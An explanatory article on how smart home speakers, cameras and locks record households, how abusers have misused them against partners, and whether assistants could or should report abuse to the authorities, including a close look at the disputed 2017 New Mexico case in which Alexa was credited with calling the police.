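# Smart home devices, domestic abuse and whether assistants should report it to the authorities

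## What does a home assistant notice, and whom does it answer to?

A smart home device is a household object with an internet connection, such as a speaker, camera, doorbell, lock, light or thermostat. Its sensors collect data, and software analyses the data and triggers an action, such as a reminder or a change in the heating. The assistant is the software that responds to the people in the home and controls the devices for them. Amazon's Alexa and Google's Gemini for Home are two of the best known, and Amazon (2026) reports "hundreds of millions" of customers for the newest version of Alexa.

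Researchers on domestic abuse now study smart home devices, which abusers have used to watch and frighten the people they live with. The same microphones and cameras could pick up signs of violence, so some people ask whether an assistant that detects abuse should report it to the police. The answer depends first on what the devices record and who controls the records.

### What the devices record

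A smart speaker keeps very little of the sound its microphones pick up. It compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of a wake word, such as "Alexa". According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the speaker does not store audio or send it to the company's servers until it finds a match or someone presses a button. A light then comes on and the speaker streams the request to Amazon, along with a fraction of a second of sound from before the wake word. Amazon's software turns the speech into text, carries out the request, and closes the stream when it determines the exchange has ended.

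Speakers sometimes record without the wake word because they mistake another sound for it. Amazon calls this a "false wake", and its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* confirms that the audio is saved in the account's history with everything else. Google has the same problem, and McNeal (2026), in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*, reported a June update meant to reduce accidental activations. Amazon's Follow Up Mode lets a person keep talking to Alexa without repeating the wake word, and the company turns it on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on large language models. Owners can set some Echo speakers to detect particular sounds, such as smoke alarms and breaking glass. Some Echo devices also use ultrasound to detect whether anyone is in the room. According to Amazon's *What Is Presence Detection?*,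 this happens on the device, which sends the company a signal that it has detected someone but no audio.

Ordinary smart speakers do not record continuously, so a quarrel within range will usually leave no record unless somebody addresses the speaker or says something that sounds like its name.

Cameras keep more, and Google's activity log for its Nest cameras sorts events by type, such as a familiar face, an unfamiliar face, a person talking or breaking glass. A lock's history is less detailed, but it can show when people come and go. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020), a paper on responsibility for data in smart homes, mentions parents who learn from the lock's log when their children got home, and a husband who monitors the lock to follow the household's movements. Google can store this kind of device history for up to 60 days, and thermostat history for up to two years.

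### From waiting for commands to interpreting a room

Older voice assistants wait for a command, and older cameras send alerts such as "person detected" and leave the owner to check the footage. Google set out to change both when it opened early access to Gemini for Home in October 2025. Its launch post, *Gemini for Home*, describes a move from "alerting and recording" to "interpreting and understanding". In the post's example, a camera alert identifies a postal driver who puts a package on the porch and walks away.

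The change is clearest in the written descriptions. A camera that once logged "activity or animal detected" may now log "dog barking and digging in garden". Descriptions can also cover sound, and Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* lists nine kinds, including doorbells, footsteps, loud crashing, screaming or crying, and gunshots. The camera's microphone and audio recording must be on, and something the camera detects by sight, such as motion or a person, must first trigger a recording. Speech is not on the list, so a threat made in a calm voice would add nothing to the description, though the camera may well have recorded the words.

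The software compiles these events into a Home Brief, a summary of the day that arrives each evening with video clips. The brief can name people, and Google's *What's new* (2026), a page for companies that build on the system, gives the sample "Julie delivered flowers to Marina upstairs." Residents with the right access can also ask questions about the video history, either by typing or by talking to a speaker or display. One of Google's examples is "What time did the kids get home?"

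A 2026 update let cameras trigger routines in the home. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* explains that the user describes an event in plain language and picks the cameras that should look for it, and the event then sets off a routine. Google says "anything your camera can see" can serve as the trigger. Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands*, reported in November that Google was still repairing failed live streams and missing event thumbnails on older Nest cameras. The system's written descriptions are also sometimes wrong.

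Amazon offers much of the same across more products. Amazon's *Use Camera Event Summaries with Alexa+* explains that customers with cameras from Ring, Amazon's home security brand, can ask Alexa+ "What happened around my house today?" and get a summary. Google's summary, by contrast, arrives every evening without a request. According to Amazon's *Use Ring AI Features with Alexa+*, Alexa+ can also describe aloud whoever is at the door and search recorded video in response to a question. Ring advertises written descriptions of motion events and a video search that covers the past 180 days.

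Amazon's closest equivalent to the camera automations is narrower. *How Do Alexa Occupancy Routines Work?* describes routines that start when a device detects somebody nearby, recognises a particular face, or detects nobody for about seven minutes, without anyone giving a command at that moment. The 2025 Echo models combine camera, sound, ultrasound and Wi-Fi signals so that Alexa can act on events in and around the home. Amazon's example is a warning that the garage door is unlocked after ten at night.

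In October 2026 Amazon put a camera in a speaker, the Echo Studio with Home Camera. Kerns (2026), in *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera*, was unconvinced by the suggested uses, such as holding up a cereal box to reorder it. The owner can also use the camera to see the room from a phone while away.

For a household with an abuser in it, the important change is that monitoring takes less work. Somebody used to have to watch hours of footage, which gave people a little protection. Software that describes the day in writing, with names, removes that work for anyone who wants to keep track of a partner. The same software would also make it possible to consider detecting abuse automatically.

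### Who holds the account

Somebody in the home controls the account behind all these records. Google calls that person an Admin. Admins have access to every device and setting, the video and audio from the cameras, and the history of who was at home. They can delete any of that history, and they can add or remove people, including other Admins. Other residents can join as Members, who see camera and lock history only if an Admin permits it, and who need another permission to turn cameras off or edit automations. Only adult Admins get Gemini's camera features, so a Member doesn't receive the Home Brief even when she appears in it.

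Couples can share control more evenly. Google recommends Admin access for "trusted partners", and two Admins have the same powers, but either can end the arrangement by removing the other. If a couple separates and one partner leaves the home in the app, the people who stay can lose access to the locks, cameras and thermostats that partner set up.

Amazon attaches Alexa's history to the customer's account. Anyone who can open the account can read the transcripts. Amazon's *Review Your Alexa Voice History* explains that they can also play the recordings and filter them by device or profile. An account holder can choose to save no recordings, but Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation. In most set-ups, if a resident asks the kitchen speaker for a helpline number, the account holder can find that request.

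One person so often ends up with these powers largely because of how households buy things. Jang, Chhabra and Prasad (2017) observed in *Enabling Multi-user Controls in Smart Home Devices* that one family member often buys the device and links it to a personal account, and then the whole home uses it. Most products at the time gave a person complete access or none. Google's Member role, which began as a public preview in December 2024 according to CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update*, allows levels of access in between, but the Admin still chooses them.

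Later researchers often return to *Who's In Control?* (2019), in which Geeng and Roesner studied how people interact in homes with several users. They describe a "smart home driver", the person who takes charge of the devices. Drivers matter most when something goes wrong, and other occupants depend on them for access to the devices. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) credits the study with tracing tensions between residents, and ways of easing them, through the different phases of a device's life.

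*We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes "pilot" users, who bring new functions into the home, from "passenger" users, who live with the result. Its survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, found this arrangement common.

The person who sets up the devices gains control of them, without necessarily meaning any harm. But the account gives a controlling person the same powers as a considerate one. *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) treated domestic abuse as a problem that better design for several users had not yet solved.

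### Abuse, and what an assistant could do about it

Intimate partner violence is physical, sexual or psychological harm by a current or former partner. It overlaps with coercive control. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), a briefing from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, defines coercive control as a pattern of abusive behaviour over time that creates fear and denies a person independence within a relationship. The pattern may or may not include physical violence. Men most often do this to women in intimate relationships, though it also happens between people who are not partners. People who suffer such abuse are called victims, though many prefer the word survivor.

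Cameras and speakers register single events, such as a scream or a crash, but can miss a pattern of abuse. A man who checks the lock's log every evening to see when his wife came home produces no such event, because each check is ordinary use of the product. eSafety makes a related complaint about surveys of violence, which tend to ask about single incidents and so miss the ongoing pattern that does the harm.

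The makers of a home assistant could design it to do nothing when it picks up something that looks like abuse, which is roughly what a plain smart speaker does now. This adds no new danger, but it doesn't help the victim.

A home assistant could speak to the person at risk, perhaps to offer a helpline number or ask whether she wants help. It would first have to work out which resident she is. It would also need a private way to reach her, because everyone in the room can hear a loudspeaker.

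A home assistant could tell the account holder. Existing products come close to this. A Gemini camera that picks up screaming can include it in a description, and a short version of that description can go to an Admin's phone. The message may bring help if the Admin is the victim's mother, away for the weekend. But if the Admin is the abuser, he learns what the system has detected, and eSafety warns that an abusive person may become more abusive on learning that someone is seeking help.

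The assistant could instead contact someone the victim has chosen, such as a friend, relative or support worker. She would have to name that person beforehand, and the name would have to be stored where the account holder could neither read nor delete it. An ordinary settings page would not work, because anyone with Google's Admin role can manage every setting in the home.

Last, the assistant could call the authorities, and it matters a great deal who decides. In a requested call, a person in the home asks the device to ring the emergency number. In an automatic report, the software classifies what it has picked up and contacts the police or another outside body without being asked. The victim may not learn of that report until officers arrive, when the person she is afraid of learns of it too.

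## How have abusers used smart home devices?

*Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (Bowles, 2018), published in the New York Times in June 2018, brought this kind of abuse to wide attention. It drew on more than 30 interviews with victims, their lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman turned on her air conditioner and it switched off without her touching it. Another said the code for her front door changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Abusers controlled such devices through phone apps, and some continued after moving out.

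People who called helplines said they felt they were going crazy, and other people sometimes thought so too. A woman who says her husband knows what she said in the bedroom can sound delusional. Ruth Patrick, who ran a domestic violence programme in Silicon Valley, told Bowles that medical facilities had held some of her clients for psychiatric assessment after this kind of abuse. At a shelter in San Rafael, California, some residents realised they had been living with abuse only after a few days away from home.

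All the victims who spoke to Bowles about their own homes were women, many of them from wealthy areas where people had adopted the devices early. Support workers and lawyers backed up their accounts, so there is good reason to think the abuse was real. The article doesn't show how often it happened, because nobody seemed to be counting cases. Some manufacturers said they had received no reports, and several police officials suspected the abuse was happening but had not yet dealt with a case.

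### What abusers do with the devices

The first interview study devoted to the subject came five years later. For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people in the United States, of whom three were victims and 17 were advocates. The advocates were case managers, lawyers and other staff of support organisations who help victims plan for their safety and deal with the courts. The interviewees described 39 instances of abuse through connected devices. The researchers counted each combination of victim, device and type of abuse as one instance, so a woman whose partner used both a camera and a thermostat against her would appear twice.

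They also published how many participants had met each pattern, either in a particular case or as something they had noticed in their work.

| What abusers did | Participants who described it |
|---|---|
| Hid trackers in cars, bags or toys | 14 |
| Hid cameras in the victim's home | 13 |
| Spied through cameras, doorbells or baby monitors that the victim knew about | 11 |
| Disturbed the home with heat, light, sound or screens | 7 |
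| Followed movements through the logs and alerts of alarms, garage doors or lights | 5 |
| Kept using known cameras or doorbells after moving out | 4 |
| Read data from televisions, routers or speakers | 3 |
| Cut off devices or internet access, or locked the victim out | 2 |
| Tracked a smart car through its app | 1 |

These counts are a poor basis for ranking the patterns. Four of the advocates, all from one organisation, answered as a group, and all four are counted in each of the three largest figures. The count of seven for disturbances comes from a list that names one advocate twice. The most familiar pattern, a tracker under a car seat, does not involve a smart home device.

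Victims had agreed to some of the cameras in these accounts, to keep an eye on a child or a pet. One man installed cameras around the house and said they were to protect the family. Other abusers could still see inside the home after they had left it, sometimes under a restraining order.

An abuser can also keep track of someone without seeing or hearing them. Alarms, garage door openers and motion-activated lights show when a person leaves and comes back. One victim who lived with all of this called it "the equivalent of feeling like you're in jail". In another case, an abuser used a smart speaker to find out when the victim would be at the grocery store, and went there to confront them.

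Other abusers wanted the victim to notice. They flickered the lights, changed the temperature, played things on the television or talked through a speaker. The lights kept one victim awake, and the temperature changes also raised the energy bill. Some abusers set nude photos of the victim as the background on a screen in the home.

Only two participants described lockouts or cut connections. One abuser changed the code on the couple's shared smart lock, locking the victim out of the house. Another changed the Wi-Fi password to keep the victim off the internet. A third disconnected the victim's devices to stop them from seeking help. These cases matter for any plan to have an assistant call for help, because one that relies on the home's internet connection could be cut off in the same way.

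Sugiura, Button and colleagues (2024), in *The technification of domestic abuse*, analysed 146 cases from the media, 117 of them from the United Kingdom, and interviewed 21 professionals in England and Wales who work with victims. They describe abusers who changed the heating to upset or inconvenience a victim, and others who used a video doorbell to see who came and went. An Alexa account that stays shared after a relationship ends can also reveal the victim's new address.

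### Why it is hard to prove and risky to stop

Stephenson and colleagues listed 21 barriers that victims and their helpers face, six of which make it harder to find out what is happening. A household device seldom shows who controlled it, so a victim can be certain that her partner is changing the heating and still have no proof. "But who else has that control?" one advocate asked about such a case. Ring's doorbells logged when somebody watched the live video, but at the time of the study the log did not show who was watching, and any user could delete it. People also stop noticing a device that has always been there and always worked. One victim believed a partner who denied having access to the doorbell, and later found his phone among its authorised devices.

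The other four barriers to finding out arise when devices are hidden. Many devices are discreet by design, and the victims in these accounts had only searched by hand, with few knowing what to look for. Even when a mechanic or technician searched thoroughly and found nothing, victims felt little relief because they still could not be sure that nothing was there. Several people found out by luck. One noticed the low-battery light on a hidden camera, and in another home a Wi-Fi technician saw unknown cameras connected to the router.

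The remaining 15 barriers make it harder to stop the abuse. Victims are often dealing with violence, a divorce or a custody dispute at the same time, so resetting a router is a low priority. Many do not know which settings to change. One victim's friend took a couple of hours to change the Wi-Fi password and reconnect everything in the house. Getting rid of the devices can be expensive and can leave the victim without lighting or an alarm they need.

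Device ownership also causes problems. One victim stayed in the family home with the children after the partner left. Amazon said it could not unlink the Ring doorbell without the partner's password, and the victim learned that the divorce court would have to decide who controlled the smart light bulbs.

Outside help was uneven. A police officer told the same victim, "You probably know more about this than I do." Even helpers who tried hard could not promise results. Some victims had no money or time for specialist help, or had become afraid of technology in general. Advocates often did not know whom to recommend. They also had little training in the devices, many clients at once, and only a partial picture of abuse that might have gone on for years.

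Two of the barriers are legal. About half of the participants said that many of these acts, such as watching video from one's own doorbell, are not crimes in themselves. A restraining order can also make an abuser leave the house without making him give up the accounts that control its devices. Jennifer Becker, a lawyer at the women's rights group Legal Momentum, told Bowles in 2018 that remotely turning on someone's television might not breach a no-contact order. Courts do sometimes help. At one hearing, a judge asked an abuser for the code to a thermostat, which let the victim reset it. In another case, a man barred from the family home faced further charges for breaking his bail conditions by accessing recordings from its Alexa device.

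The most dangerous barrier is that the abuser may notice a change. An app can alert him, and if he lives in the home he can see that somebody has moved or unplugged a camera. About half of the participants in Stephenson and colleagues' study raised this. Police helped one woman remove a tracker from her car, and within days there was a new one. An advocate thought the woman had ended up with more than ten over several months. An abuser who lives with the victim can reverse what she has done, and some abusers retaliate with more abuse. Becker had given Bowles the same warning about disabled devices.

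Many victims therefore leave the devices alone and watch what they say and do around them. Switching everything off can also isolate the victim further, as Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Bowles. An assistant that intervened on a victim's behalf would put the victim in the same danger if the abuser could see what it had done.

The study gives strong evidence of how this abuse works and why it lasts, but less evidence of who suffers it. Most participants were white women in the American Midwest, 13 of the 20 came from two organisations, and only three spoke from their own experience. The advocates had worked in the field for an average of 8.7 years, so they had seen many cases, but they often met a client only once and never learned the outcome.

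### Four routes to abuse

Many cases never reach the police, so *Abuse Vectors*, a companion study by Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, looked for them on the web. In October 2021 the researchers ran 25,000 queries through Google and collected 70,399 different pages. They used a classifier to discard pages that looked irrelevant, then examined 320 by hand, mostly those that had come up for the most queries. Of these, 162 dealt with deliberate abuse using a smart device. The target was a partner on 118 of those pages, and other targets included relatives, roommates, neighbours and nannies.

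The pages mentioned 32 types of device. Seven were made for secret spying, and the others included doorbells, thermostats, kettles, mattresses and toys. Video was the most common form of surveillance and appeared on 94 pages. Fourteen pages described concerns about an intercom feature on Alexa devices, which connects a call without anyone in the room accepting it. The device chimes and shows a green light, but someone who can't see it may miss the signal. Two pages covered the case of a man convicted of eavesdropping on his victim through a wall-mounted iPad that controlled the smart home. He had connected to its microphone from his phone.

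The researchers sorted the methods by whether the victim knows about the device, whether the abuser owns it, and whether he is using it for its main purpose. This gave them four "abuse vectors", or ways an abuser can use a device against someone.

The researchers call the abuse Covert Spying if the victim does not know the device is there or cannot tell where it is. They call it Unauthorized Access if she knows about the device but the abuser does not own it and should no longer have access. For example, one woman's former partner had moved out but could still change her heating.

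When the abuser owns or co-owns a device that the victim knows about, the researchers classify the abuse by whether the device would still be usable without the function he uses. A speaker is still usable without its intercom, so listening in through the intercom counts as Repurposing. A security camera is useless if it cannot capture video, so watching a partner through one counts as Intended Use.

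The scheme is helpful because different types of abuse need different remedies. A victim of Covert Spying needs a way to find the device, but that doesn't help someone whose former partner still has the password. There, the account holder needs to be able to remove him. Courts in New York State can also order an abuser to stop remotely controlling devices in the victim's home, although Stephenson and colleagues note that this is rare. Manufacturers can deal with some Repurposing by restricting a secondary function or making its use more obvious.

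Intended Use is the hardest to prevent, and would also be the hardest for an assistant to detect, because the device is doing what the company sold it to do. If a man turns down the heating on a winter night to punish his partner, the thermostat records an ordinary command, and only someone who knows the couple could tell why he did it. Sugiura and colleagues make a similar point about location-sharing apps, which a couple may use to meet up after work but a man may also use to control where his partner goes.

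The 162 pages include advertisements for spying equipment and advice on catching an unfaithful spouse, alongside news reports and victims' own posts. The researchers did not check whether each incident had happened or test whether each device could do what a page claimed, and they included methods that were merely plausible. Some of the 32 devices may therefore never have been used in a real case. Still, the list seems close to complete for what people discuss in English. When the team repeated the search eight months later on a different search engine, DuckDuckGo, they found 56 new relevant pages but only one new method.

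### How common it is

Abuse through phones and online accounts is far more common than abuse through household devices. The best recent comparison comes from Germany, where the initiative Ein Team gegen digitale Gewalt ("a team against digital violence") surveyed 175 people who work in women's shelters and advice centres. Schwarzbeck (2026) reported the results in November in *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an*. The workers said abuse through technology came up in 51 percent of their consultations. In 90 percent of those cases, the abuser had got into the victim's devices or online accounts. About a quarter involved a messaging account that the abuser had linked to his own computer, and 3.2 percent involved smart home devices.

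That last percentage appears to refer only to cases involving digital abuse. If so, smart home devices came up in less than 2% of all consultations.

The headline of Schwarzbeck's article, which translates as "half of all violent partners also attack with technology", goes further than the survey. The workers were describing consultations, and the people who reach a shelter or an advice centre are a small and probably unrepresentative part of all abuse victims. German police link the internet to about 13 percent of the partner violence they record, but another German study suggests that victims report only around five percent of such acts.

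The researchers expect that they missed cases. Support workers can only count digital abuse that they recognise or ask about, and some victims say nothing out of shame. The initiative also advises shelters on digital abuse, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is large, though that would hardly explain a low figure for smart home devices. Those devices are probably easier to miss than a hijacked account, because people stop noticing them and they leave little proof. But the true share could be several times 3.2 percent and still be far below the figure for phones and accounts.

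Stephenson and colleagues also considered abuse through connected devices less common than other abuse through technology, and they had trouble finding people to interview. Their 39 instances cannot be used to estimate how common such abuse is, because they deliberately recruited 20 participants who had all encountered it.

Support services have recorded a sharp rise in referrals, but in a much broader category than smart home abuse. Refuge, the largest specialist domestic abuse charity in the United Kingdom, has a team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse. It received 967 referrals between April 2025 and March 2026, up 78 percent from 542 the year before. Some of the people referred sought help with debts or car loans. The number who reported economic abuse rose from 198 to 414, but the number who did not also rose, from 344 to 553, so economic abuse alone does not explain the increase.

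Home devices may explain very little of the rise. Refuge's examples of the team's work include phone tracking software, deepfakes and control of a victim's online banking. When the charity published figures for the calendar year 2025, it attributed the rise to wearable technology, according to The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at ‘alarming’ rate, charity warns*. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* says that reports to Refuge of hidden surveillance and misused smart devices keep growing, but gives no number.

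Referrals also rise when more people learn that a service exists, or when support workers get better at recognising the problem. Refuge's team started only in 2017 and was the only one of its kind in England. The charity can use the number of referrals to work out how many staff it needs, but estimating how many people live with this abuse would also require knowing how many never ask for help.

A survey of the general population could avoid some of these problems, because it would reach people who have never called a helpline. For *Can Prosuming Become Perilous?*, Sovacool, Furszyfer-Del Rio and Martiskainen (2021) surveyed 1,032 British householders and held focus groups with 18 people. About 60 percent of the men said they had a good or very good idea of what smart systems are, compared with 49 percent of the women. The researchers infer that women could be more exposed to abuse by a partner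 who knows the technology better. This fits victims' accounts, but people's ratings of their own knowledge are weak evidence of who controls the devices at home. About a third of the women and a slightly smaller share of the men were comfortable with smart systems monitoring family members.

Sovacool and colleagues surveyed people about smart systems, and one respondent said that couples sometimes use the technology to spy on each other. The team did not ask the other respondents whether this had happened to them, because it considered the question too sensitive for a general survey.

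## Have smart speakers really called the police?

In July 2017, American and British news outlets reported that a smart speaker had overheard a man attacking his girlfriend and had called the police. Emergency services did receive a call that night, but nobody has shown that a speaker made it. In several later cases, victims did reach the police by asking a device, but they used a phone or a watch rather than a speaker.

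### The Tijeras case

On 2 July 2017 Eduardo Barros, aged 28, was house-sitting at his girlfriend's parents' home in Tijeras, New Mexico, with her and her daughter. *Voice-Activated Device Calls Police On Man Who Was Allegedly Beating Girlfriend*, a CNN story by Hassan, drew on the criminal complaint, which alleged that Barros became angry about a text message his girlfriend had received, accused her of cheating and threatened to kill her if she called the police. At about ten that night the Bernalillo County Sheriff's Office received a 911 call.

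Emergency operators then rang the woman's phone. According to the complaint, Barros saw the caller ID, threw her to the floor and kicked her at least ten times in the face and stomach. Deputies found her outside the house, bruised and swollen. Barros had barricaded himself inside, and they arrested him after a standoff of about six hours. These accounts come from the days after the arrest, before any trial, but they agree on the main events.

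Accounts differ on what made the call. The sheriff's office first announced the case in a news release on 10 July, which BuzzFeed News quoted in *Did Amazon's Alexa Really Call The Cops During A Domestic Dispute?* According to the release, Barros asked the woman, "Did you call the sheriff?", and the question prompted a device "known as 'Alexa'" to contact the police. The release also said that the woman yells "Alexa, call 911" on the recording of the call. Sheriff Manuel Gonzales thanked "this amazing technology" for helping to save a mother and her child.

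The release contained two explanations for the call. Either the man's question set off the device by accident, or the woman requested the call by shouting to it. The recording doesn't show which is correct. An emergency line normally starts recording once a call has connected, so the shout probably came after the call had begun. She may have been repeating a command that had already worked, or shouting at a speaker while another device was on the line.

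Amazon denied that its speaker could have made the call. A spokeswoman told CNN that Alexa could only call other Echo devices or people with the Alexa app, and had no connection to the public telephone network. The company also told BuzzFeed News that the words "call the sheriff" would not start an emergency call. When the television station KIRO 7 asked Alexa to call 911, it replied that it couldn't help and said to use a mobile or landline phone.

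Detective Roger Garcia gave a possible answer to this objection. In Click2Houston's *Alexa's call to 911 might have saved domestic abuse victim*, he says that the call came from the home telephone number and that he believed the speaker was connected to that telephone. The victim had told him that the speaker, not anyone in the house, called 911 while the couple were arguing. After Amazon's denial, a spokeswoman for the sheriff's office also said that Alexa had worked together with the home phone system, according to the ABA Journal's *Amazon disputes report that Alexa called 911 during a domestic assault*.

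Amazon later sold an accessory, the Echo Connect, which Android Authority describes as a link between an Echo and a landline. But according to the company's statement in July 2017, no such link was possible at the time. The woman's parents, who owned the speaker, tried to call the police through it after the attack and failed. If Garcia was right about the number, the simplest explanation is that somebody used the home telephone, though that contradicts what the victim told him.

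Others suspected that a mobile phone had made the call. In 2017, Apple's assistant, Siri, could already call 911 from an iPhone. A writer at the security company Sophos guessed that the word "Alexa" had done nothing and that a phone's assistant had picked up "call 911". Glenn Platt, who studied interactive media at Miami University in Ohio, suggested that the Echo might have triggered a call from a phone with the word "sheriff" in its contact list. A call from a mobile phone would explain why the operators rang the woman back on her mobile, which CNN could not account for, but not why the dispatchers saw the home number. A phone's assistant also normally responds only to its own wake word.

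None of these explanations fits all the evidence. The sheriff's office soon became less certain, telling KIRO 7 that it "presumed" Alexa had made the call but that this was "unknown". It could confirm only the victim's statements and the recording.

### How the story spread

Reports of which device was involved changed several times in the first few days. *Smart Home Device Called 911 To Break Up Domestic Assault*, from the trade publication Voicebot, records that ABC News first named a Google Home speaker and then switched to an unnamed "smart home" device. Voicebot tried the suspect's question on a Google Home. The speaker didn't respond to it without the wake phrase and, when asked properly to call 911, replied that it couldn't make calls yet. An early ABC report, *Smart home device alerts New Mexico authorities to alleged assault*, said the speaker was connected to a surround sound system,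 but later accounts said it was connected to the home telephone. CBS News noted in *Amazon's Alexa credited with possibly lifesaving 911 call* that the complaint mentioned both "Alexis" and a "Google smart radio".

Reporters then corrected some versions of the story. CNN's first version, which survives as WTVR's *Amazon Echo device called 911 during attack, authorities say* (2017), stated that an Echo had overheard the question and placed the call. CNN later rewrote the text and headline and added a note about Amazon's response. The Associated Press's *Sheriff* (2017) also stated as fact that the question had prompted Alexa to dial. A more careful Associated Press version reported only that deputies believed a voice-activated device was responsible, and that their spokeswoman wasn't sure which one.

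Two years later, a radio station's website was still presenting the original story as fact. WILM's *Amazon Alexa Calls Police On Man Who Was Allegedly Beating His Girlfriend* (2019) says the smart speaker mistook the question for a command and dialed 911 on the landline. Its account of the call omits Amazon's denial. Voicebot had warned in 2017 that the story could become an urban legend if nobody challenged it.

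### Victims who asked a device for help

The evidence for later cases is stronger. In January 2025 Lee Thomas attacked his girlfriend, Emma-Louise Kelly, for more than half an hour at her home in Chorley, in northern England. The police came after she shouted at Siri to "call 999", the British emergency number, according to the Lancashire Evening Post's *Siri saved my life when boyfriend was attacking me* (2025). Thomas pleaded guilty and went to prison.

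Kelly also had smart speakers in the house, but her call for help went through on her phone. TVOverMind's *Domestic Violence Victim Reveals How Siri Saved Her Life During Horrifying Attack* reports a television interview in which she described shouting to both Alexa and her phone, without knowing whether either would work. "He smashed up all the Alexas just in case," she said. Her phone was lying in a corner of the room when the call connected. Officers took about 20 minutes to arrive.

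TVOverMind dates the attack to New Year's Eve and the newspaper dates it to 11 January, so at least one has the date wrong. Both say Kelly called through Siri, and she says she later listened to the recording of the call at court, which makes hers the best supported of the publicised calls.

In October 2022 a woman in Washington State called 911 from her Apple Watch when her estranged husband, Chae An, attacked her. The call went through but did not stop him from abducting her. He took the watch and smashed it, according to KGW's report of her statement at his sentencing. He then tied her up, drove her away in a van and buried her alive in the woods. She got free and reached a stranger's house, KIRO 7 reported, and a judge later sentenced him to 165 months in prison.

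Three shorter American reports come from police sources:

- In Rochester Hills, Michigan, a woman used Siri to call 911 while her fiancé was threatening her with a hunting knife. He then grabbed the phone and ran, and had gone by the time deputies arrived. WXYZ attributes the account to the county sheriff's office.
- In Georgia, a man punched the mother of his child and broke her phone, but Siri still worked on it and she called for help. Classic City News took this from the police report.
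- In San Antonio, Texas, a woman and a man armed with a steak knife struggled over her phone, and Siri dialled 911. The phone ended up under a couch, and the operator stayed on the line and heard her screaming. KENS 5 relied on what she told the police.

The San Antonio case is hard to classify because the woman had been trying to call the police, but it isn't clear that she asked Siri to do it. The other calls were requested, and the police or a court helped confirm each of them.

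In all five of these cases, the attacker took, broke or fought over a device. A voice command helped because the victim did not need to hold the phone, and in two cases the attacker did not immediately reach it. A smart speaker can also be used without being held, but it usually sits in plain view and everyone in the house knows what it is for.

News reports cannot show how often such calls succeed, because they seldom cover a woman who shouts at a speaker and gets no answer. If she dies, there may be no record that she tried.

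Smart speakers sometimes bring help indirectly. Amazon has published a customer's account of a fall in her bathroom that left her on the floor for nearly an hour. Her watch could not connect to her phone, so she called out to the Echo Dot in her bedroom and used it to reach her adult children. They came and had to call the ambulance themselves, which shows the product's limit. Amazon chose to publish a flattering story, but the Echo Dot can do everything it describes.

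### Accidental calls and automatic reports

A device makes an accidental call when it mistakes speech or a touch for a command. Fortune (2023) reported that in January 2023 Siri contacted the emergency services while Jamie Alleyne, a trainer at a gym in Sydney, was with a client. About 15 police officers, some of them undercover, came to the gym, and there were several ambulances outside. The officers asked for Alleyne by name, but he didn't know why they were there.

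Speakers make comparable mistakes. In 2018 an Echo recorded a woman's conversation at home and sent it to one of her contacts. According to her account in Fortune (2018), Amazon's engineers confirmed this from the logs. No police were involved, but the incident makes the sheriff's first theory about Tijeras a little less strange, because an Echo can mistake ordinary talk for an instruction and act on it. If Amazon was right, however, an Echo could not dial 911 in 2017.

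Some devices do call the emergency services without being asked. On 22 January 2022 an Apple Watch called 911 in Hermosa Beach, California, after its owner fell off an electric bicycle. Officers found him unconscious in the road. According to MacRumors' *Automated Apple Watch Feature Saves Unconscious Man's Life* (2022), the watch uses motion sensors to detect a hard fall, then taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and displays an alert. It calls for help if the wearer doesn't respond.

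Apple offers a similar function for severe car crashes. The device plays the emergency services a recorded message that the owner has been in a crash and is not responding, and gives the approximate location. Owners can turn the function off.

Automatic calls about accidents depend on two conditions that are missing in cases of abuse. A fall or crash produces a sharp physical signal, and the person at risk gets a chance to cancel the call. If a speaker sounded an alarm before reporting violence, it would also warn the attacker, who could cancel the call himself.

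None of the publicised abuse cases involved an automatic report. Even the sheriff's first account of the Tijeras case does not describe one. In that account, the device misheard a question as a command, and would have done the same in a harmless conversation. The police did not allege that it detected a woman in danger, so the case is not evidence that a home assistant can recognise abuse.

### What the main speakers can do now

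Amazon, Google and Apple handle requests for emergency help differently, and a frightened person may not know how the speaker in the room will respond.

An Amazon Echo does not call 911 by default. If a household has set up an emergency contact, "Alexa, call for help" makes the speaker call and text that person. According to Amazon's *What Is an Alexa Emergency Contact?*, the contact receives a message when somebody chooses them for the role. Alexa's calling service also excludes other three-digit numbers, including 211, an American number for local social services.

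Amazon sells a fuller service, Alexa Emergency Assist, only in the 50 US states. With a subscription, the same words connect the caller to Urgent Response, a team of trained agents who can send for the police, the fire department or an ambulance. Someone has to speak to the agent and describe the emergency. According to Amazon's *Urgent Response FAQs*, if the caller is cut off or says nothing, the agent may ring back on the Echo. If nobody answers, the agent calls up to three emergency contacts and asks their permission to send help.

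That procedure could endanger a victim. The returning call overrides the speaker's Do Not Disturb setting, so it would ring aloud in the room, much as the operators' call alerted Barros in Tijeras. Households can also list up to 25 contacts, and Amazon's *What is Alexa Emergency Assist?* confirms that they all receive notifications when a helpline call starts and when it ends. If the abuser set up the service, he may be on the list, or may have chosen the people who decide whether to send the police.

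A person who cannot speak safely can text from the Alexa app to start a call, according to Amazon's *Call Urgent Response with Alexa Emergency Assist*. This requires a phone, which the person could use to contact the emergency services directly. The service also fails without power or an internet connection, and customers must pay any fines for false calls.

Google's speakers can make ordinary phone calls only in the United States and Canada, and Google states that they cannot call emergency services. Its instructions still describe the older Google Assistant.

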